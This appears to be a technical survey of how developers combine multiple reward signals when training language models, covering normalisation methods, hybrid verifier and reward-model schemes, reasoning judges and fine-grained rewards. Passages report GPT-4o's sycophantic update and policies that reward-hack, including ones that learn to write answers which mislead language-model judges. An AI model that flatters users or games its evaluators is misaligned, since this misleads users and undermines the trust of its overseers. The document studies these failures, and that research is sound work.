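A later experiment only partly supports the earlier result. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, trained the same two models on the same kind of task and tested them on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the smaller model (33.8% versus 32.6%) but lower with the larger one (35.6% versus 36.3%).

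### When one criterion is easier

Liu and colleagues also trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. On five benchmarks, the models trained with GDPO exceeded the limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four.

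Writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one. Both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Because the full length reward is easy to get, training can still favor short answers at a low weight, as long as the loss in correctness is small enough.

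Changing the reward itself was more effective. A short answer then earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The plain sum gives 1 to both a short wrong answer and a long right one, while the conditional reward gives the wrong answer 0. The table shows how this change affected DeepSeek-R1-7B on the AIME 2024 competition.

| Length reward given to | Method | Accuracy (%) | Over the limit (%) |
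|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The conditional reward added 3.1 points of accuracy with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO. Switching from GRPO to GDPO added 2.9 points without the conditional reward and 4.4 with it. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of normalisation, although the competition has only 30 questions, so a three-point gap is about one question. The conditional reward also made the weights more useful. With it, the share of overlong answers rose steadily as the weight on length fell from 1 to 0.25.

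A condition like this is one way to require that each answer be balanced. Brevity can't make up for a wrong answer, just as helpfulness can't make up for an unsafe one under the rule that takes the lower score.

### When a criterion rarely varies

GDPO magnifies rare passes and failures as GRPO does, but separately for each criterion. Suppose seven of eight answers have the right format. The mean is 0.875 and the sample standard deviation is 0.35, so the one failure gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35. If four of the eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +0.94 for correctness and each wrong one gets −0.94.

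Now suppose the badly formatted answer is correct. Its two advantages add up to −1.54, so training makes it less likely. A wrong answer in the right format gets a higher total, −0.58. If the raw rewards were simply added, both answers would have scored 1.

The effect also changes the goal of training. If a policy passes a criterion on a given prompt with probability $p$, the plain reward trains the policy to increase $p$. With large groups, and ignoring the normalisation over the batch, dividing by the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ trains it to increase $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead. Raising $p$ from 95% to 100% adds 0.45 to this quantity, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10, so GDPO gives the first gain over four times as much weight.

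That can be what the developer wants. If the criterion is safety, a rare failure may deserve a large penalty. The effect is harder to defend when the differences are only noise. He and colleagues give an example with four answers, in which one criterion varies by just ±0.05 around its mean. Normalisation turns these differences into advantages of ±1.41. The best answer on the other criterion gets an advantage of +1.73 for it, but can still rank below an answer that scored higher on the noisy criterion by chance.

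Several methods from 2026 address this objection by changing the weights during training. He et al. weight each criterion by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its rewards across the batch divided by their mean. For a pass-or-fail criterion with pass rate $p$, this is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so the weight is 0.23 when 95% of answers pass and 1 when half do. Adding these weights to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy slightly, from 33.8% to 34.0% with the smaller model and from 35.6% to 36.6% with the larger one.

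*DVAO* (2026) weights each criterion by the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of its rewards within the group:

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

If these weights multiply GDPO's separate advantages, each $\sigma_k$ cancels the one that GDPO divided by. What remains is the plain weighted total, minus its mean, over a new denominator:

$$\sum_k \tilde{w}_k A_k^{(j)} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\big(r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

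This removes the magnification, but it also returns the answers in each group to the order GRPO gave them. In a group of two, totals of 0 and 1 again get the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2.

Wang and colleagues base the weights on how much room for improvement is left. Their method, SA-MRPO, computes the average reward for each criterion over the batch and expresses it as a fraction $s_k$ of the possible range. The new weight is

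$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that across the batch 95% of answers have the right format and 50% are correct. If $\gamma$ is 0.75 and the original weights are 1, the weights become 0.11 for format and 0.59 for correctness. The correct but badly formatted answer now gets about +0.29 instead of −1.54, and the well-formatted wrong one about −0.52. The sign of the correct answer's advantage changes when $\gamma$ passes 0.42.

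They compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, again with rewards for correctness and brevity. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics benchmarks, followed by the standard deviation across the two or three training runs of each method.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0 | 487 |
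| DVAO | 40.0 ± 2.2 | 508 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3 ± 2.7 | 574 |
| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 856 |

GDPO had a large lead over GRPO and produced shorter answers, which is good evidence for separate normalisation on this task. Comparing GDPO with SAW and SA-MRPO is harder because those two methods produced much longer answers. They may have improved the combination of accuracy and length, or just increased accuracy at the expense of brevity. SAW and SA-MRPO produced equally long answers, and the 2.5-point difference between them is not much larger than the variation between runs.

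In separate tests with other models, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. The method doesn't protect a criterion that the policy has already mastered, and a low average reward doesn't always mean that improvement is possible. If a criterion's scores are low because the scorer is faulty, SA-MRPO will keep giving that criterion a high weight.

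Batch averages also work poorly with checklists. A criterion such as format applies to every prompt, so its average is fairly reliable, but a checklist item written for one prompt can be averaged only over that prompt's answers.

Developers can also adjust only the weights that need it. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a model that suggests six edits to an image. Five rewards score each set of suggestions, and the training algorithm normalises each reward separately within groups of eight sets. Only the weights for length and diversity change during training. The researchers capped the diversity weight because too much pressure for variety can make the model invent unrelated objects.

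### Flattery in GPT-4o

A poor balance between rewards has also affected a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals for criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term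 feedback.

This can happen with a weighted sum even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, and the user-feedback reward is 0.5 higher for the flattering one. If the developer adds the feedback reward with a weight of 0.5, the candid answer still leads by 0.05. With a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and training then makes flattery more common.

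OpenAI has not published its reward weights or an experiment that isolates the new signal. The update also changed memory and added newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company suspects that the combination led to the flattery. The case supports the general point that adding a reward changes the influence of all the others, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery the thumbs ratings caused.

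OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releasing the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same feedback that the new reward was based on, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well in them. OpenAI released the update because of these results and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

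## Hybrid rewards: combining verifiers with reward models

The scores in a weighted sum usually measure different qualities. Developers can also use a verifier and a reward model to measure the same quality, such as the correctness of a mathematical answer. This can help because verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while reward models mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

The table adds stricter reward model thresholds to the earlier figures, which come from Tao and colleagues' 750 answers to hard-to-check mathematics problems. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct.

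| Judge | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 68.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7 | 46.4 | 67.7 |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2 | 33.5 | 72.7 |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8 | 23.9 | 76.6 |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4 | 18.1 | 78.5 |

At a threshold of 7, the reward model accepts fewer correct answers than the checker and still accepts almost one wrong answer in five. It is a poor replacement for the checker, but it could be useful for rechecking the answers the checker rejects. The figures imply that about half of the 750 answers were correct and that about a quarter of the checker's rejections were mistakes.

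A reward model's errors do more damage in training than in a single test. When Tao and colleagues trained a policy on the reward model alone, using problems the checker could not grade, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. Accuracy did not collapse when they used the same reward model on problems with easily checked answers.

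### Four ways to combine them

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a problem. The verifier accepts two, which the reward model scores 4 and 2, and rejects the other two, which the reward model scores 3 and −1. The table shows three ways of turning these verdicts and scores into one reward. The last column is HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization), Tao and colleagues' method.

| Verifier | Reward model | Sum | Gate | HERO |
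|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Plain addition gives a wrong answer the same reward as a correct one. Both rewards are above the group's mean of 2.5, so GRPO makes the wrong answer more likely. A larger weight on the verifier would give the correct answer a higher reward than the wrong one here, but a reward model's scores have no fixed range, so a weight that works for one prompt may fail for another.

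A gate counts the reward model's score only if the verifier accepts the answer. In the GDPO experiments, the rule that rewarded brevity only in correct answers was a gate. A gate gives rejected answers zero, so an accepted answer with a negative score would rank below them unless the developer shifts the scale. If the verifier rejects every answer, they all get zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

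HERO uses the verifier to sort the answers into two classes and the reward model to rank them within each class. The remaining option is to use only one of the two for each task, such as a verifier for mathematics and a reward model for essays.

### Adding rules to a reward model

*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) adds rewards together for general chat, where no program can check an answer. DeepSeek-R1 explained why the preferred answer was better in each of 256 pairs, then extracted rules from its own reasoning, such as staying relevant to the question and avoiding unsupported claims. Merging similar rules cut the list to 1–2% of its original length.

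During training, a smaller language model judged whether each answer met each rule. If $q$ is the share of rules that the answer met and $s$ is the reward model's score, the reward before the drift penalty was

$$r = 10q - 7.5 + s$$

Meeting 90% of the rules instead of 80% therefore adds 1 point. The constant keeps the numbers in the reward model's usual range, but it doesn't affect the advantages because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

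On AlpacaEval 2, the trained Llama-3-8B model had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6%, compared with 16.8% for the best method that used the same reward model without rules. The judge's instructions also required an answer to be concise for a rule to count as met. With both this requirement and the rescaling removed, the win rate fell to 14.5%, below the best baseline, so the rules alone don't explain the gain.

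AutoRule's two scores are also less independent than those of a program and a reward model would be, because both scores derive from the same preference data and a language model applies the rules. When Wang and Xiong repeated the same rule checks 100 times with random sampling, the language model gave its more common verdict 83.6% of the time on average. Even so, the rules may have delayed reward hacking. During a long run, ordinary GRPO's win rate on 128 test prompts began to fall after step 52, while AutoRule's stayed high. A GRPO run with settings tuned to control length also kept a high win rate, but AutoRule did better than that run on AlpacaEval.

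### Choosing the source by task

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible and using reward models for qualities such as open-ended helpfulness. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a similar division in *OMNI-THINKER* to train one 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of task. Programs compared mathematical answers with references and ran tests on code. For general questions, the prompt listed the right answer among 15 plausible wrong ones, and the model had to write out its choice in full so that a program could compare it with the right answer. For creative writing, a language model compared two texts and either preferred one or declared a tie.

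Since GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, the different scores don't need a common scale. Joint training on all four tasks raised the win rate in creative writing from 74.2% to 83.0% but lowered average accuracy in mathematics from 55.5% to 54.8%. Training on one task after another, with code first and writing last, gave a win rate of 84.2% in writing and an accuracy of 60.4% in mathematics. Both runs used the same rewards, so the improvement came from the order of the tasks. The experiment shows that one policy can learn from both kinds of reward source, but it didn't compare different reward sources for the same task.

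### Ranking within the verifier's classes

For an answer with reward-model score $s$, HERO's reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the verifier rejects it} \\[2ex] 1 - \beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the answer's own class, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the width of each range. If both are 0.1, the accepted answers that scored 2 and 4 get rewards of 0.9 and 1.1, and the rejected ones that scored −1 and 3 get −0.1 and 0.1. As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, every accepted answer gets a higher reward than every rejected one.

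The rescaling ignores how far apart the scores are. Accepted answers with scores of 2 and 2.01 would also get about 0.9 and 1.1. If a class contains only one answer, it gets the bottom of the range, so a lone accepted answer gets 0.9.

In the four-answer example, GRPO turns HERO's rewards into advantages of +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18, whereas the verifier's rewards alone would give +1 and −1. If the verifier wrongly rejected the answer with a score of 3, HERO reduces that answer's penalty from −1 to −0.78, but training still makes the correct answer less likely.

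The verifier also makes the opposite error of accepting wrong answers, and HERO gives those answers a reward of at least 0.9. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that developers cannot in general detect accepted errors from what they can observe during this kind of training. They propose a correction that relies on audits, which separately check whether some of the answers are correct.

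### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, after light fine-tuning, on three sets of 2,000 problems. They tested it on four benchmarks with answers that are easy to check and two with answers that are hard to check. For the latter two, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with reference answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
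|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Half of each | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
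| Half of each | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO scores highest in every condition. The reward model's results in the lower rows are far better than expected from the collapse described above, so they presumably come from earlier in training. Its scores on all four easy-to-verify benchmarks are identical in the last two conditions, which looks like a copying error.

HERO achieved the best result on hard-to-verify tests, 66.3%, after training on easy-to-verify problems with both ranges set to 0.05. In that setting, it led the verifier by 9.2 points. After training on hard-to-verify problems, it led the better of the two single sources by only 2.3 points. This is surprising if the reward model mainly compensates for a weak verifier, since the hybrid helped most where the verifier was reliable.

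The way Tao and colleagues chose the problems may explain part of this. They counted a problem as hard to verify if a generated solution failed the check. Wrong solutions also fail, so the set probably includes many problems that are hard to solve rather than hard to verify.

A second model, OctoThinker-8B, started from a much lower level and gained less in absolute terms. With easy-to-verify training problems, HERO scored 32.6% on the hard-to-verify tests, compared with 30.3% for the verifier and 28.7% for the reward model. With hard-to-verify training problems, HERO scored 34.6%, compared with 27.8% for the verifier and 30.9% for the reward model. For this model, the hybrid did help more where the verifier was weak.

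Simply adding the two scores did much worse than HERO. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-verify tests, it reached between 60.2% and 61.4% accuracy with verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, compared with 61.0% for the verifier alone and 73.2% for HERO. The reward model's score clearly helped only when it was restricted to ranking within the classes. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one didn't improve accuracy on the same test, which was 71.4%.

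A better verifier can provide some of the same benefit without a reward model. Tao and colleagues trained a policy on easy-to-verify problems, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check answers against the references. The policy averaged 62.5% on the hard-to-verify tests, compared with 57.1% with the rule-based checker and 66.3% with HERO. On the easy-to-verify tests it scored only 58.1%, about the same as with the rule-based checker.

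### When the verifier rejects every answer

GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer has the same reward. HERO can still rank answers that the verifier scores the same, which Tao and colleagues consider one of its main benefits. When the verifier has rejected the whole group, only the reward model's scores determine which answers become more likely.

This makes sense if some of the rejected answers are correct. Suppose the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the verifier recognises 68.4% of correct answers, and its errors are independent. The verifier then rejects every answer in 31% of groups of eight, and 46% of those rejected groups contain at least one correct answer. A reward model that ranks the correct answer first adds information the verifier missed. If the verifier is almost perfect, however, the answers in a fully rejected group are nearly always all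 wrong, and the reward model can only rank wrong answers against each other.

Rewarding a near miss more than nonsense may still help. In one experiment by Tao and colleagues, the policy trained on easy-to-verify problems, and all accepted answers got the same reward. Grading the rejected answers raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easy-to-verify tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-verify ones. They found that grading rejected answers mattered more than grading accepted ones.

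In groups that contained both accepted and rejected answers, the reward model gave the accepted answer the higher score in 79% of pairs on average. In 13.7% of these groups, its accuracy was close to chance. But HERO uses the reward model only to compare answers that the verifier scored the same, which is probably harder than telling accepted answers from rejected ones.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make the reward model's influence much larger than intended. Suppose the verifier rejects four answers with nearly equal scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, HERO gives them rewards of −0.10, −0.03, 0.03 and 0.10. The standard deviation of these rewards is only 0.075, so dividing by it produces advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The best wrong answer gets a larger advantage than the best correct answer did in the earlier example.

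Narrowing the range doesn't help, because setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 halves both the rewards and their standard deviation, leaving the advantages unchanged. More generally, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the random error of a normalised update has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. Halving the standard deviation therefore quadruples this limit, other things being equal.

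HERO has a safeguard against uninformative groups. It multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a weight

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's original scores in the group and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average. With the settings in the training details ($w_{\min} = 0.4$, $w_{\max} = 3$ and $k = 6$), a group with average spread gets a weight of 1.7, and one with a spread 0.5 below average gets 0.52. Near-ties like those in the example should therefore have less influence.

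But if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the weight cancels just as $\alpha$ does, because it multiplies every reward in the group. Tao and colleagues' formula applies the weight to the reward, but they call the step "advantage reweighting", which suggests that they applied it after the division. They don't say whether they kept the division. Adding the weight raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy-to-verify tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math. The larger gain is nine or ten of 250 problems, which could be chance.

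In mixed groups, the weight also shrinks the update when the reward model gives all the answers similar scores, even if the verifier separates right from wrong perfectly. In an all-wrong group, a large spread in scores produces a high weight whether or not the reward model's ranking is accurate.

Leaving out the division would make the narrow range work as intended. Before any weighting, the advantages would run from −0.1 to +0.1 in the all-wrong group and from −0.6 to +0.6 in the mixed group. Developers would then have to make sure that other small rewards still have an effect, because in Liu and colleagues' GDPO experiments, the tool-calling model trained without the division never learned the output format.

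### Training a better judge

Another response to a reward model's errors is to improve the reward model. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, call their method a hybrid, but it combines two losses for training a reward model, not two sources of reward for training a policy. Their model has one shared network with two output layers. One layer gives an answer a score, and the other gives the probability of each next token. Training minimises

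$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{DPO}}$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the scores, $L_{\text{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss on the token probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. They describe the DPO part as token-level supervision because it works through the token probabilities, but the data are still comparisons of whole answers. The finished reward model also gives each answer a single score.

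Accuracy here is how often a model ranked the better answer higher, averaged over five datasets. With Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), accuracy was 69.5% with the Bradley-Terry loss, 68.6% with DPO and 74.1% with both. With the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, it was 73.2%, 75.9% and 76.5%, so the combination added little to DPO there. A reward model trained this way could replace the ordinary one in HERO, since the two methods change different parts of the process.

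A more radical option is a judge that reasons in writing before it gives a score. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, used such a judge as the only source of reward. The team includes several of HERO's developers. Training the judge and the policy took three steps:

1. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 solutions to each of a set of problems, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them correct or incorrect.
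2. Qwen3-32B learned to predict these labels by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each verdict that matched.
3. The policy then trained on 3,000 problems with the judge's scores as its rewards.

The judge was given a reference answer in only some runs. The table compares runs without references to the best ordinary reward model tested in each setting, and runs with references to a rule-based checker. The figures are average accuracy in percent on five mathematics competitions, where the policy scored 35.2% before training.

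| Training problems | Alternative to the judge | With the alternative | With the reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to verify, no references | Reward model | 36.1 | 43.4 |
| Hard to verify, with references | Rule-based checker | 35.7 | 43.2 |
| Easy to verify, no references | Reward model | 37.3 | 41.2 |
| Easy to verify, with references | Rule-based checker | 39.6 | 40.9 |

The judge beat the checker by a wide margin on hard-to-verify problems but by only 1.3 points on easy-to-verify ones. Its larger size explains some of its success, because the reward models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. But when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers with no special training, accuracy reached 38.8% on hard-to-verify problems without references, higher than with any of the reward models. Accuracy was only 35.7% when the judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is larger but does not reason at length.

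The judge's training data also affected the results. With Qwen3-32B as the judge and no special training, the policy scored 41.9%. Training the judge on the policy's own answers raised the score to 43.4%, while training it on other models' answers lowered it to 41.1% or 40.4%. The judges trained on other models' answers had become better at judging answers like those, so accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how well they would train this policy.

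Aggarwal and colleagues' main comparisons include no hybrid such as HERO, so they don't show whether a strong judge makes a verifier unnecessary. However, the researchers did find that a weak judge can be worse than a simple rule-based checker. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are objects such as matrices and sets of equations. The average over several benchmarks rose from 13.3% to 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier and to 16.3% with the rule-based checker, but fell to 9.5% with a small language model that specialises in comparing answers. The small model had agreed with people on 82.7% of a set of disputed cases, compared with 95.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. On problems with mostly numerical answers, the choice of verifier made little difference, with averages between 28.7% and 30.5%.

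Policies can also learn to exploit reasoning judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, then used them to train policies for general requests. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed reward hacking, as their scores rose with their own judge but fell with GPT-OSS-120B. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with both by learning to write answers that mislead language-model judges. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a higher rate than much stronger models achieved.

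A second language model can't replace a verifier as a safeguard, because the same trick may fool both. Aggarwal and colleagues' results in mathematics are more secure, since their tests compared final answers with reference answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of a judge's known flaws a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training starts.

Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues used as many processors to run the judge as to train the policy, and a full run took about 120 hours. A rule-based checker needs almost no compute, which is a good reason to keep one for easy-to-verify problems, where the judge added little.

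### Mixtures in released models

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 chose the reward source mainly by task. They used rules to score reasoning tasks and reward models only in later training. A flaw in a reward model therefore could not affect the reasoning stage, but the policy also got no credit in that stage for correct answers that the rules failed to recognise.

Other developers also treat kinds of task separately, though not always by giving them different rewards. According to Li and colleagues, the Qwen3 models went through four training stages, which mixed imitation with reinforcement learning and moved from reasoning to other tasks and then to general use. Cohere trained separate expert models for Command A, merged their parameters and finished with training on preferences. These accounts don't describe the reward for each answer, so they don't show whether either developer used a formula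 like HERO's.

Earlier systems also combined rules and preferences to reward the same answers. According to Wang and Xiong, DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow learned from two rewards, one for people's preferences and one from a model that people had trained to recognise broken rules, and this reduced the number of violations. OpenAI later split its safety rules into simple statements about an answer and fitted a linear model that turned them into a reward. Both systems used learned models to help apply explicit rules, so their rewards are closer to AutoRule's than to HERO's.

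## Rewards that are specific to both a place and a criterion

An answer may have a false date in its second sentence and a digression in its fifth. To separate these faults, a reward must identify where each one occurs and which criterion it violates. A checklist can show that the answer failed on accuracy but not which sentence was wrong, and most token-level rewards show which words lost credit without giving the reason. In 2023, Wu and colleagues proposed rewards that provide both kinds of detail, under the name Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

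Each reward model in their framework detects one kind of error and scores text in units that suit that error. Model $k$ divides the answer into $L_k$ segments. Its score for segment $j$, $R_k(x,y,j)$, goes to the segment's last token, at position $T_j^k$. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

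The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if segment $j$ ends at token $t$ and 0 otherwise. $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and the last term is the usual drift penalty. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer says, falsely, that water takes longer to boil there. The second says, correctly, that it boils at a lower temperature. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy. The second gets +0.3 and +0.5, and the whole answer gets +0.3 for completeness. PPO therefore receives −0.2 at the end of the first sentence and +1.1 at the end of the second, where the completeness reward is included. An ordinary reward model might give the whole answer a single reward of −0.35.

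### One criterion, placed more finely

The simpler experiment had only one criterion, toxicity. GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text, writing up to 48 tokens. Perspective, a widely used program for detecting toxic language, scored the text's toxicity from 0 to 1. In one version, the model received a single reward of 1 minus the score of the finished text. In the other, it received a reward for each sentence, equal to the fall in the score which that sentence caused.

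The sentence rewards are a case of potential-based shaping, so the two versions rank finished texts identically, and any benefit must come from where the rewards are placed. The table shows the highest toxicity among four continuations, averaged over prompts. It also shows perplexity, a rough indicator of fluency that measures how unlikely the text is under a larger language model. Lower is better for both.

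| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One score per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One score per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The results are averages over three runs. Toxicity also fell much faster during training with sentence rewards. Wu and colleagues searched for settings that gave the two versions similar fluency, and ended up with a drift penalty of 0.3 for the single score and 0.1 for the sentence scores. A weaker penalty normally lowers toxicity but makes the text less fluent. The sentence-level version was better on both measures, so the weaker penalty can't explain the whole result. Sentence rewards require more calls to the toxicity program, one for each sentence.

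### Three kinds of error in long answers

The main experiment used questions that need a paragraph-length answer, with Wikipedia passages to draw on. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a small language model, to imitate 1,000 human answers. The model then answered 2,853 other training questions, and paid workers marked the errors in one answer per question. The reward models learned to detect three kinds of error.

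| Error | Unit | Agreement between workers (%) | Accuracy of the reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83 | 69.6 |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92 | 77.8 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85 | 70.9 |

Agreement between workers determined the units of text to score. Two workers seldom marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a sentence contained a false claim and on whether a stretch of text between commas or semicolons was irrelevant. Missing information has no position in the text, so its score covers the whole answer. The workers didn't check irrelevant text for accuracy.

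The relevance and accuracy models return +1 or −1 for each unit. The completeness model returns a graded score, and Wu and colleagues trained it on comparisons between answers. To build the comparisons, they had the workers correct each answer, traced the corrections back to the passages, and ranked other answers by how much of that material they covered.

For comparison, the same workers chose between pairs of answers, and an ordinary reward model learned from their choices. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question. The reward model trained on the comparisons picked the better answer only 57.2% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that people judge specific faults more reliably than overall quality.

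After PPO, the workers compared the two policies' answers to 200 test questions. They preferred the fine-grained policy's answer in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained policy's in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. This difference, 61 wins against 49, could easily be due to chance. The result was clearer on completeness alone, where the fine-grained policy won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors. Preference training made the text more irrelevant or repetitive than before reinforcement learning.

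This comparison can't show why the fine-grained policy did better, because the two policies differed in where in the output they received rewards, how many criteria those rewards covered and the labels used to train the reward models. A preference model that is right 57% of the time would provide a poor training signal wherever its scores were applied.

### Relevance as a brake on length

Wu and colleagues also varied the weight on relevance, keeping accuracy at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3. The last row of the table comes from a separate test on development questions, in which they removed the relevance reward. On those questions, a relevance weight of 0.3 gave an average length of 102.

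| Relevance weight | Sub-sentences rated relevant (%) | Sentences rated accurate (%) | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7 | 76.0 | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5 | 86.0 | 0.24 | 110 |
| 0 | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.74 | 179 |

Wu and colleagues don't give a unit for length, but it is almost certainly tokens, because the policy could write at most 200 tokens and an average of 179 words would have exceeded that limit. Without a relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers.

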